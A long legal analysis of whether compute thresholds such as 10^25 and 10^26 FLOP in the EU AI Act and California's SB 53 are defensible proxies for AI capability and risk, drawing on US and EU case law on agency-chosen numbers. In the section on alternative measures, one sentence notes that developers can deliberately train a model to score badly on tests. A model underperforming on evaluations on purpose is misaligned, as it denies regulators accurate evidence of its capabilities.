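According to the editors' note in Erben and colleagues' report, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, began studying the rules on general-purpose models after the Parliament and the Council reached their deal in December 2023. Its first, internal study concluded that more scientific work was necessary. A pool of 15 outside experts then worked from September 2024 to June 2025, and the Centre published six of their studies on 14 October 2025, more than a year after the Act became law.

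These studies probably cannot make up for a thin record of reasons for the Act, since the Parliament and the Council must rely on information they had when they adopted it. The studies also don't record the legislators' original reasoning. When Erben and colleagues write that the legislators "likely" set 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time, they are inferring that purpose from the Act's wording.

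The studies would also be awkward evidence for defending the 10^25 threshold in court. Erben and colleagues found no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and recommended raising it to 10^26 because 10^25 would catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But a developer could not win simply by citing that recommendation, because EU judges do not fault a law with hindsight, and advice from 2025 does not prove a manifest error in 2024. Erben and colleagues also accept that 10^25 "may be reasonable" if the aim is to cover a broader range of models, and say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

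Legislators had a chance to change the threshold in 2026, when they amended the AI Act in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The six studies were already public by then. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25 and shows no amendment. The institutions' lawyers might argue that keeping the figure was a second decision, made with better evidence. They would need to show that somebody had reconsidered it, because leaving an article unchanged is weak proof that anyone did.

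The Joint Research Centre's editors mention that it had given scientific support to the legislative process since 2020. If it advised anyone on compute in the autumn of 2023, a short memo from then would be more useful in court than all six published studies. The published studies can still inform decisions the Commission has yet to take, such as a delegated act with a new threshold.

The timing rule would work similarly for an American agency. A department that proposed 10^26 in 2027 could cite the European research, as long as it put the studies in its record and let commenters respond to them. It would then have to address the fact that the studies' recommendation of 10^26 is based on European considerations, including how many models EU regulators could examine.

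### Borrowed numbers

Much of the resemblance between the American thresholds comes from copying, which legislatures are free to do. A few months after Biden's executive order, Wiener introduced SB 1047 with the same figure. SB 53 reused it, and New York and Illinois then matched California.

A federal agency may use another body's work as evidence, but it can't accept that work uncritically. In *City of Tacoma v. FERC* (2006), a case about a hydroelectric project, the federal appeals court in Washington said that one agency could rely on another's expert opinion but could not blindly adopt its conclusions. There is hardly any expert opinion behind 10^26 to rely on. If an agency cited California, it would be relying on a figure that came from SB 1047 and, before that, most likely from an executive order that set it temporarily and gave no reason for it.

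In 1971 OSHA took its benzene limit of 10 parts per million, which it tried to lower later that decade, from the American National Standards Institute, a private body. It needed no evidence of its own because Congress had allowed it to adopt such standards for a short period. But the institute had been concerned mainly with benzene's other toxic effects, so it hadn't chosen the limit to prevent leukaemia. An agency that borrows a compute threshold would face the same difficulty. Biden's figure determined who had to send reports to the government, so it might be a poor guide to which models need a licence.

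The one good reason for copying a threshold is that developers benefit from having a single threshold to track. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds elsewhere when it reviews the definitions, and align with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. A federal agency could give uniformity as a reason for 10^26 and support it with evidence on the cost of complying with several definitions. This might justify choosing 10^26 over 2 × 10^26, but it would not show that either number served the aim of the agency's own statute.

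### Is "it captures the frontier" reason enough?

Supporters of the thresholds can reply that critics are asking for more precision than the laws needed. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On this view, legislators only had to look at the models on the market in 2023 and choose a number that separated the most advanced from the rest, without calculating the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

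Safety is another reason to start at the frontier, because new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, before anyone has had time to test for them or prepare. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter that helps regulators identify the models worth examining and makes companies invest in understanding the risks. If crossing a threshold leads mainly to reports and tests, an imprecise threshold does limited harm. This reasoning applies well to SB 53 but less well to the AI Act, which also requires developers above 10^25 to reduce the risks they find.

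Critics can accept the purpose and still ask whether anyone checked that the number achieved it. If the press reports are right, the EU's negotiators did not discuss whether 10^25 would cover GPT-4 or Gemini, the obvious candidates for the frontier in December 2023. In that case, they only hoped that the threshold "captures the most advanced models". They could easily have made a rough check by listing models in a one-page table with the public estimates of the time.

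California's record fails a similar check. In September 2025, the committee named four examples of frontier models, including DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reports that the model underlying R1 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those figures is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues report that about a fifth of R1's compute went into later training, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24, a twenty-fifth of California's threshold and less than half of the EU's. So one of the committee's examples is not a frontier model under the law it was explaining. The Legislature may have accepted that, since it wanted to cover only the very top models. But the committee did not discuss the mismatch, and a federal agency with such an example in its record would have to discuss it.

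The most advanced model of its day is also not necessarily dangerous, as Newsom argued in his SB 1047 veto message. Supporters answer that nobody knows how dangerous the newest models are until someone has examined them. That answer justifies reporting and testing duties better than heavier ones. An agency that wanted to restrict the release of models above a threshold would need evidence about their risk as well as their size.

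Covering frontier models is clearly a sufficient reason for a state legislature to choose a threshold. It is probably sufficient for the EU legislature too, provided the institutions can produce some facts about the models of 2023. A federal agency would also need to explain in its rule which models it meant and why it drew the line between them and other models.

The explanation also becomes outdated because the threshold stays fixed while frontier models advance. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

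## Whether training compute is a defensible proxy

Updating the 10^25 figure would achieve little if training compute were the wrong thing to count. The EU's legislators counted operations because they expected them to indicate capability, and they cared about capability because of the harm it might do. A developer could challenge either the link between compute and capability or the link between capability and harm. American judges have often reviewed agency rules that limit one thing to control another, mostly in pollution disputes.

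### What judges ask of a proxy

The dust from cement kilns contains toxic metals that are hard to measure directly, so the EPA limited the dust instead. An association of lime manufacturers, some of which also made cement, objected that the metals were a "very small and variable" part of the dust. The EPA estimated the metals' share at about 1 per cent on average and never worked out how much it varied. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, nevertheless upheld this part of the rule in *National Lime Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). It reasoned that kiln dust always contained the metals and that equipment capturing the dust also captured them, so the agency did not need an exact ratio.

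The judges also warned that dust might no longer be an appropriate proxy if a cleaner fuel cut the metals without a matching cut in the dust. They had sent back a related part of the rule, and the EPA now had to consider whether kilns could switch to such fuels.

Later judgments drew three conditions from the case. The pollutant must always be present in the proxy, equipment that controls the proxy must also capture the pollutant, and controlling the proxy must be the only way plants reduce the pollutant. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), Judge Sentelle called this test instructive but also cited judgments that asked only for a "close relationship" or a "correlation". The EPA lost that case because it had reused old limits as proxies for three other pollutants and then declined to answer objections, arguing that the limits were long settled. The court took no position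 on whether the proxies were sound. A federal agency would make the same mistake if it borrowed California's 10^26 threshold, used it for a new purpose and treated the figure as settled.

An agency also has to defend the level at which it sets a proxy. In *U.S. Sugar Corp. v. EPA* (2016), the D.C. Circuit told the EPA to explain why it could limit carbon monoxide from industrial boilers as a proxy for certain organic pollutants, but left the limits in force. In 2018, the same court faulted the EPA for loosening limits on carbon monoxide without explaining how the new ones would still reduce the organic pollutants as far as the law required.

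Training compute only helps to predict what a model can do, whereas metal is physically present in kiln dust, so the court's judgments on predictions are a closer match. In the early 1990s the EPA had to decide which of 189 hazardous air pollutants posed a high risk even in small quantities. It simulated how pollution spreads from a typical factory, assuming that every pollutant was a gas at 20°C leaving a single ten-metre chimney, and so predicted the same concentration for all 189. One of them, MDI, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, is a solid at that temperature. The EPA had proposed to check its results against reported emissions, but it dropped that check from the final rule. When manufacturers pointed out the problem, it replied that it "still believes" the simulation suited MDI. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), Judge Ginsburg struck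 down the classification of MDI as high-risk because there was no "rational relationship between the model and the molecule".

The opinion is more favorable to simple methods than that result suggests. A simulation does not have to fit every case, and an agency need not justify it again for each chemical. But the more rigidly the agency applies the simulation, the more closely a court will examine the agency's response to a company that brings specific evidence of a poor fit.

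The EPA's position was weaker still in a case about waste from aluminium smelters. The carbon linings of smelting pots absorb cyanide, arsenic and fluoride, and the EPA required companies to treat the linings before burial. It checked the treatment with a laboratory test that imitated a municipal landfill. However, the one company treating the waste at full scale buried it in its own landfill, where extremely alkaline conditions made these substances dissolve more easily. The limit for fluoride in the test was 48 milligrams per litre, but the liquid draining from the landfill contained 2,228. The EPA admitted that its test did not model these conditions well and kept it anyway. In *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), Judge Randolph found this arbitrary and struck down the treatment standard. The court relied on measurements taken after the EPA first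 adopted the standard, because the agency had since reopened the question.

An agency defending a compute threshold could therefore concede that the threshold misjudges some models, but if it conceded that compute no longer tracked capability, it would have to explain why it was keeping the threshold. The threshold would also be easier to defend if companies could contest their classification, as they can under the AI Act. A cut-off at 10^26 operations with no way to contest it would be an inflexible use of the proxy.

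The EU counterpart is suitability, the first part of the proportionality test. It is easier to satisfy than the three conditions from the cement case because judges ask only whether legislation is manifestly inappropriate. The AI Act's legislators set themselves a higher standard by asking for "strong predictors".

### From compute to capability

The case for using training compute as a proxy began with scaling laws. In 2020, a group led by Jared Kaplan reported that a language model's errors in predicting the next word fell smoothly as its size, training data and compute grew. Erben and colleagues show a similar pattern across 231 language models. They add that training compute grew by a factor of 100 million in about a decade, while language models gained many new abilities. An agency could reasonably cite this history to show that compute matters.

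Showing that compute identifies dangerous models would take more evidence. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with scores averaged over many tests and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A law concerned with help in making biological weapons depends on how models perform on a few such tasks. Even among the leading models, rankings vary by subject. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its combined capability index and on the mathematics benchmarks, but not on the software engineering benchmarks.

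The link between compute and capability has also weakened for pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, because developers now gain a good deal from later steps that use less compute. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent on a standard test of mathematical reasoning, using about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent. Erben and colleagues still think that extensive pre-training is a necessary foundation, and that no other available measure predicts capability better before release.

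*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls pre-training compute "a good example of how a proxy can go wrong", because more now depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and on the compute used to run the finished model. This criticism applies only partly to existing law. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward the total, so a threshold on cumulative compute still captures effort that developers shift from pre-training to later training, but neither counts the compute used to run the model for its users.

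The age of the evidence is a bigger difficulty for an agency. The 231 models date from 2012 to 2023, before developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. An agency writing a rule now would need to show that total training compute still separates stronger models from weaker ones, and the scaling laws of 2020 alone would not be enough to show that.

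### How quickly the meaning of 10^25 changes

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If the amount needed halves every h months, then after t months a fixed amount of compute achieves what originally took 2^(t/h) times as much. The most cited estimate, based on the 231 models, is a halving time of 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its 95 per cent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, and a similar halving time of 9 months for image recognition.

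Other methods mostly give similar or faster rates. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between companies, they put the gain from better algorithms at around threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more".

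The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with the least compute so far and measures how fast that minimum fell. The result depends on subjective weights and leaves out commercial models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate well. Replying to comments on the forum LessWrong, the author pointed to three capability levels that the doubtful models did not affect, where the minimum fell 16- to 26-fold a year.

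The table works out what each rate would mean for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years from now.

| Estimate | Halving time | Yearly fall in compute needed | In two years, 10^25 FLOP does the work of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, slow end of the interval | 14.3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 × 10^25 today |
| 231 language models, central estimate | 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 7.2 × 10^25 today |
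| Prices, after adjustment | 7.6 months | 3 times | 9 × 10^25 today |
| 231 language models, fast end of the interval | 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 4 × 10^26 today |
| Epoch AI's "ten times" | 3.6 months | 10 times | 10^27 today |
| MIRI | 2 months | 60 times | 3.6 × 10^28 today |

On the central estimate, the model would be as good as one trained today with about seven times the compute. Performance tends to improve by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute, so a sevenfold increase gives about 86 per cent of that improvement, not seven times the capability. On the same estimate, a developer could match today's 10^25 FLOP model with about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

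The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast. MIRI measured how fast developers match capability levels others have already reached, perhaps by copying their methods or learning from their outputs. This does not show that a small model could overtake the best ones at the same speed.

Even the central estimate is an average over uneven progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The gains also depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of compute, a decade of better algorithms might have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. At the scale of modern models, the usual estimate is 22,000-fold. A regulator that assumed the compute needed for a given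 level of performance halves steadily every 8.4 months would be projecting a trend that came largely from one change.

A regulator could also directly measure how the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute changes over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by choosing a reference amount of compute, collecting the models within a factor of about 1.4 of it, and tracking how their estimated capability rises from year to year. The regulator could repeat this at its own threshold and include the result in its record.

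How much the drift weakens compute as a proxy depends on what the threshold is for. If legislators wanted to cover every model as capable as GPT-4, a fixed threshold misses more of them each year, because newer models reach that level with less compute. If they wanted to find the strongest models of each year, efficiency matters less. All developers benefit from better methods, and companies have tended to use the compute they save to train larger models, so compute can still distinguish among models built at the same time. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise using compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative, which helps the Act's defenders, although a fixed threshold will match that definition less well over time.

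### From capability to risk

Much less evidence connects capability with risk. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "poorly understood" and expect it to change over time. A model that can find security flaws becomes less dangerous once the owners of vulnerable systems have fixed those flaws, and other AI models may help fix them. A model also poses different risks when anyone can download it than when a company serves it behind filters, though its training compute is the same.

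The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted" because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". On this view, more compute does not consistently mean more risk.

Erben and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They answer the objection that small models increasingly outperform large ones by pointing out that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. They agree that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification, and would replace them with a threshold chosen to cover a fixed number of top models. Hooker also complained that the rules did not say how to count compute for newer kinds of model, and they recommend counting it from the hardware, which works for any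 design. Because the threshold will become outdated, they want a body with technical staff to review it continuously.

Only some of these answers would help in court. The EU's lawyers could rely on the power to designate smaller models, because it is already in the AI Act. The other answers mostly describe a better system than the one legislators adopted, but a judge has to review the one they adopted. California could not rely on a designation power, because SB 53 gives nobody the power to designate a model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

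*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds "a clear lack of consensus" in the literature on compute thresholds. Some researchers favour them if regulators use them well, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only in combination with measures closer to the risk. This disagreement does not by itself make a rule arbitrary, but an official who called compute an established measure of risk would be overstating the evidence, and anyone challenging the rule would quote the critics.

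The uncertainty about capability is also multiplied by the uncertainty about danger. Suppose nine in ten models above a threshold were highly capable, and one in ten highly capable models were seriously dangerous. Only about nine in a hundred models above the threshold would then be dangerous, even if the evidence linking compute to capability were excellent. That could justify asking all hundred developers for a safety report, but banning all hundred models would be hard to justify. If the statute required a finding of significant risk, as in the benzene case, the agency would also need evidence for the one-in-ten figure.

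### Where the proxy breaks down

Some methods of building AI produce capable models with little training compute. Similarly, a cleaner fuel in the cement case might have cut the toxic metals without cutting the dust.

A distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, can come close to its teacher with far less compute, and the Commission does not count the teacher's training toward the student's total. Including it would be difficult because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can say how much of a teacher's training ends up in any one student. They mention one public dataset whose makers used 17 different models, many with undisclosed compute. The loophole is smaller when the same company trains both models, because the teacher may be above the threshold, in which case the company already has duties. A rival that trains a model on the teacher's outputs may have none.

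A larger gap is that training compute doesn't count the compute used to run a model. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or if it writes several answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches duties to run-time compute. It concludes that the laws miss "an entire class of high-capability deployments". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut run-time compute by about a factor of ten. If the trade-off worked equally well in reverse, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with ten times the usual compute might match one trained with 10^25 or more.

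Erben and colleagues consider run-time compute outside the scope of rules for developers, because customers decide how much of it to buy. That is a sensible division of responsibility, but training compute alone still doesn't fully predict what a model can do, since developers themselves offer settings that make it reason for longer. Regulators who rely on training compute would do well to test models at the highest such setting.

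Reinforcement learning is more of a problem for counting training compute than for using it as a proxy. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each practice move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A count limited to the learning step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the practice games, since they were useful only for training that one model. As long as the law counts the compute used for practice, a model that learns this way still has a high total.

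The proxy fails for a different reason with narrow biological models. A model trained on genetic or protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen even though it can't hold a conversation. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that systems trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks. Executive Order 14110 addressed this by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. The EU and state thresholds apply only to general-purpose or foundation models, so a specialised biological model can fall outside them however much compute is used to train it. Lawmakers may prefer to control such models through other laws, but then they cannot present the compute threshold as protection against all biological risks from AI.

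The most concrete complaint a developer above the threshold can make is about open-weight models close to the frontier. DeepSeek's R1, for example, is below the threshold, yet California's committee called it a frontier model. A company with duties under SB 53 could ask why a comparable rival has none. Other developers can also build on an open-weight model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, so a developer can change what a downloaded model does with relatively little compute.

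*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that spreading training over many small clusters could hide large training runs from governments. This would make a threshold harder to enforce, but it would not make compute a worse guide to capability, because the total compute would still be large. Dangerous models trained below the threshold would be a more serious problem for the proxy, and the paper treats their absence as a condition for thresholds to work at all.

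### Would another measure do better?

Courts in both systems can ask about alternatives, and several measures could replace compute or supplement it.

Training cost is the closest substitute for training compute, since it measures the same computation in money, but it is harder to determine. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with about 7 million dollars, while the Commission has cited tens of millions of euros for the same amount. Estimates differ partly because it is unclear whether to include staff and failed experiments. Computation also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, so a fixed sum buys about 1.8 times as many operations after two years. A cost threshold would therefore need adjusting for cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

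A company's total spending is easier to find in its accounts, but it describes the company rather than any one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. That figure covers much more than training, such as answering customers' questions. A spending threshold would reliably identify the largest laboratories, but it could burden their harmless models. Like a compute threshold, it would also miss a small company that built a strong model cheaply.

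Revenue has similar limits. California uses it to identify companies that can afford heavier duties, but a company can release a dangerous model before it has earned anything.

The number of users is more closely related than training compute to some of the harms that concern the EU, such as disinformation, because a persuasive model that nobody uses can't influence an election. It is a poor guide to the risk of biological weapons, where a single user might be enough. It also comes too late, since a company learns how many people use its model only after release. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* describes a choice between training compute, which regulators can measure reliably but which may be a poor proxy, and usage data, which may track risk well but may be hard to collect. The paper suggests that a threshold combining compute and test results might improve on either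 one alone.

Test scores measure capability more directly than proxies such as training compute, but developers can only obtain them once a model exists. Developers can also deliberately train a model to score badly.

### Compute as a first filter

Training compute has practical advantages that most of these criticisms do not undermine. A developer knows it early, as the AI Act's recitals point out. Outsiders can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran, without seeing the model or its data. Usually only organisations with a lot of money use large amounts of compute, so a high threshold also spares universities and small companies.

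These advantages make compute suitable as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, and courts would probably accept a rough proxy in that role. In the MDI case, Judge Ginsburg noted that Congress had asked for pollutants that "may" pose a high risk, and so seemed to expect a list that included too many pollutants. The EPA lost because it had removed the step that would have corrected the list. In the AI Act, a developer's right to contest the presumption could provide that correction.

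A filter also has to miss few dangerous models. Tests can show that a flagged model is harmless, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested. Such misses include distilled models and models that rely on extra reasoning at run time, and they are likely to become more common as methods improve. The EU can respond by designating individual models, whereas California would have to amend its law.

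A federal agency could defend compute as a way to find models that deserve attention, provided it said so in the rule and did not present the number as a measure of danger. It should also include the kind of check that the EPA dropped, for example by testing a sample of models just above and just below the threshold every year and publishing the results. If the two groups were equally capable, the agency would need a new explanation or a new threshold, because under *Columbia Falls* it could not keep both unchanged.

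## Why this number and not another

A check like that would have to compare fairly wide groups of models, because two models trained with 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations will usually be about equally capable. The developer of the larger one can therefore complain that a threshold between them is arbitrary. This complaint can mean two different things.

Calling the threshold arbitrary can mean that nobody has a reason to prefer 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25. That is true, but moving the line would not help, because a developer at 1.2 × 10^25 would then make the same complaint. The Commission also allows a 30 per cent margin in estimates, so officials often could not tell which of the two lines a model had crossed.

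Calling a compute threshold arbitrary can also mean that nobody has a reason to prefer 10^25 operations to 10^26. That choice decides whether tens of models fall under the law, and the gap between the two numbers is much larger than any error in counting operations. Evidence could help with this choice, so a court can fairly ask for it.

### Numbers before American judges

In the 1990s, long-distance telephone companies paid local companies to connect their calls to customers. The local companies had been near-monopolies, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) capped their prices. In 1999 the FCC decided to loosen the caps in each metropolitan area as competitors arrived. A full study of every market would have taken too long, so it counted the switching offices in which competitors had installed their own equipment. For one type of connection, a local company gained some freedom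 to set its prices once competitors had equipment in 15 per cent of its offices, and much more at 50 per cent.

The long-distance companies called the FCC's percentages arbitrary, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed in *WorldCom, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001). Quoting an earlier case, Judge Sentelle wrote that an agency "may not pluck a number out of thin air". The agency does not have to find the best threshold, but its number has to fall within a "zone of reasonableness". The FCC had called its percentages "policy determinations", and the court said this label alone would not have protected them.

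The FCC had looked at only a few local markets. It found that where competitors had equipment in about 18 per cent of offices, they also had more than 2,000 miles of fibre. It thought its count understated competition, since some competitors bypassed the offices altogether. This evidence could not show that 15 per cent was a better threshold than 13 or 20, but it did show that competition was substantial at around that level.

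The FCC also required more signs of competition before it gave a company more freedom, and it set higher percentages for services where it thought abuse was more likely.

Judges also pay attention to how much a rule demands. In 2011 the ATF, the federal firearms bureau, tried to stop Mexican drug cartels from buying guns in the United States by ordering dealers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas to report anyone who bought two or more semi-automatic rifles of certain types within five business days. A trade association objected that most of these dealers had never sold a rifle that later turned up in Mexico, and argued that the ATF should have singled out the few who had.

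The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. Jones* (2013). About 70 per cent of the guns that Mexican authorities had seized and traced over five years came from Texas, California and Arizona, and the court did not require a more precise line. The ATF did not have to explain why it had not adopted the association's alternative, because the association had not suggested it when the ATF invited comments. The court noted that each report took 12 minutes to fill in. It also cited an earlier ruling that judges will leave a line to the agency if it does not look irrational and the challenger has not shown that its consequences are "in any respect dire". The Fifth Circuit (2013), another federal appeals court, rejected a similar challenge to the order six weeks later.

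The APA doesn't formally require better reasons for more burdensome rules, but in practice a court has little reason to examine a threshold closely if crossing it only means filling out a 12-minute form.

An agency can still lose a court case over a number. Some people with hearing loss use telephones that display captions, and a fund financed by telecoms companies pays captioning providers by the minute. Sorenson, one of the providers, gave its phones away. Payments from the fund rose sharply, and the FCC suspected that people who did not need captions were using the phones. In 2013 it decided that the fund would pay for captions only on phones that were sold for at least 75 dollars or came from state programmes.

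In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's 75-dollar minimum price, calling the rule "mystifying". The FCC had no evidence of fraud and none that a minimum price would prevent it. It also did not explain how it arrived at 75 dollars. The idea of a minimum price seemed to come from a letter by one of Sorenson's competitors, and the letter offered no evidence either. The FCC argued that it could rely on its own predictions, but the court said they had to rest on "some logic and evidence, not sheer speculation".

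*Sorenson* does not prove that an unexplained number is enough by itself to invalidate a rule. Because the FCC could not show any fraud, a minimum price of $50 or $100 would have failed too. An agency that copied 10^26 from California could probably offer better evidence of a problem than the FCC did, but it could not explain any better how it arrived at the figure.

### An airport with 1.7 million passengers

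EU judges have reviewed a threshold that came out of a political bargain. *Directive 2009/12/EC* (2009) required airports to consult airlines about airport charges at least once a year, supervised by an independent authority. The original proposal covered airports with more than a million passengers a year or more than 25,000 tonnes of cargo. The final version covered those above five million passengers, plus the busiest airport in each member state, whatever its size. The European Parliament and the Council gave only a general reason for setting a minimum size, that small airports did not need EU rules on their management and funding.

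The law covered Luxembourg's only airport, Findel, which had about 1.7 million passengers, but not Hahn in Germany, with 4 million, or Charleroi in Belgium, with 2.9 million. Luxembourg sued, claiming unequal treatment. Advocate General Mengozzi, the Court's adviser on the case, wrote in *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Mengozzi* (2010) that the combination of the two criteria resulted from a "laborious compromise". He did not count this against it, because the choice only had to avoid being manifestly inappropriate. He also thought the burden on Findel was "very slight", since Luxembourg itself estimated the extra cost at no more than 50 cents per passenger.

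The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive on airport charges (*La Cour confirme la validité de la directive sur les redevances aéroportuaires*, 2011). It reasoned that airlines have a strong interest in flying to a country's main airport, which tends to be near the capital and to attract business travellers who care less about price. Such an airport could therefore abuse its position even if it was small. The Court also saw no manifest error in leaving out the larger regional airports.

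Luxembourg's main complaint was about the rule for main airports, so the Court never had to ask why the other threshold was five million instead of four. Still, the Court knew that legislators had reached a number by bargaining and did not hold that against them. That would help the Parliament and the Council explain why the AI Act's threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days, but only so far, because the AI Act's duties cost far more than an annual consultation, and that cost matters for proportionality.

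A number is easier to defend when officials can say what it stands for. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users represents a tenth of the EU's population, according to PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status*. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, argued that the provisions containing the threshold violated equal treatment and proportionality, according to the legal journal eucrim. The General Court rejected the argument in September 2025. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that marketplaces can help traders sell dangerous or illegal products. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal.

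Anyone can see that a shop used by a tenth of the population is large, even though a tenth is a round number too and Zalando might have asked why it was not a twelfth. Few people could tell that 10^25 operations is large without a list of models to compare it with. Zalando's case was also largely about counting. The Commission counted more than 83 million users and Zalando around 30 million, so the rules on whom to count mattered more than whether the threshold was 40 or 50 million. The same may happen with compute, where counting the operations used for synthetic data or reinforcement learning can move a model across a threshold.

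A numerical threshold breaches EU law when a subordinate body uses it to exclude cases that a higher rule covers. Member states must carry out an environmental assessment of every project that could have significant effects. Austria required one for changes to airports only if they were likely to add at least 20,000 flights a year, and in 2013 the Court of Justice found this contrary to EU law (Avionews, 2013). If the Commission ever raises the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, the new number would likewise have to fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

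### Why nobody can justify the last digit

In 1928, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic defence of such lines in his dissent in *Louisville Gas v. Coleman*. Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages unless the debt fell due within five years, and the majority of the Supreme Court saw no good reason for the distinction.

Holmes started from the undisputed point that the law may treat extremes, such as childhood and maturity, differently. People pass from one to the other gradually, so the law has to switch at some point on the way. Any point will look arbitrary on its own, because one slightly to either side would do nearly as well, so the lack of a reason for the exact point is not a defect. Holmes concluded that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". The Supreme Court quoted the passage with approval in 1974, when it upheld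 a village's rule that no more than two unrelated people could share a house.

Holmes's argument settles the dispute over 1.1 × 10^25. It helps less with 10^26, because Holmes assumed that people know roughly where a reasonable line would be, as they do with the end of childhood. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP would clearly be too low for a law about the most advanced models, since a single chip of the kind that trained Llama 3.1 could reach it in about three days. It is much less obvious whether 10^25 or 10^26 is more reasonable.

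The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule took up this harder case in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015). Sometimes the evidence does not allow an agency to rank its options, or even to say how likely each outcome is. The agency must still choose, since doing nothing also has consequences and more research may not be worth doing. It then has a good reason to choose but no reason to prefer any one option, like someone escaping a fire through one of two identical doors. Vermeule argues that picking an option is rational in such cases, and that a judge who demands a further reason is asking for something that does not exist.

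Vermeule's argument is persuasive, but it applies only when officials have looked for evidence and still cannot decide between, say, 10^25 and 3 × 10^25. The FCC could have looked for fraud before it picked 75 dollars, and the EU's negotiators could have listed the leading models of 2023. An agency that relied on the argument in court would still have to meet *State Farm*'s requirements for decisions under uncertainty.

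The legal scholar Adam Kolber questions whether the law has to switch at a single point. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), he calls a law smooth if a small change in the facts makes a small difference to the legal result, and bumpy if it can make the result jump. Income tax is fairly smooth, because a higher rate applies only to the income above each step. A compute threshold is very bumpy, because one more day of training can bring a whole set of duties. Smooth rules can be hard to administer, and Kolber does not claim that every jump is wrong. But he thinks lawmakers should have a reason for making legal consequences jump when what the law is meant to address varies gradually.

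Some jumps are unavoidable because some duties, such as notifying the Commission of a new model, either apply or don't. Other duties can vary by degree, such as the amount of testing, the depth of an audit or the size of a fee. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) advised California's working group to combine compute thresholds with tiered requirements, carve-outs and exemptions. The FCC similarly granted price freedom at two levels. With several steps, a mistake about any one number does less damage.

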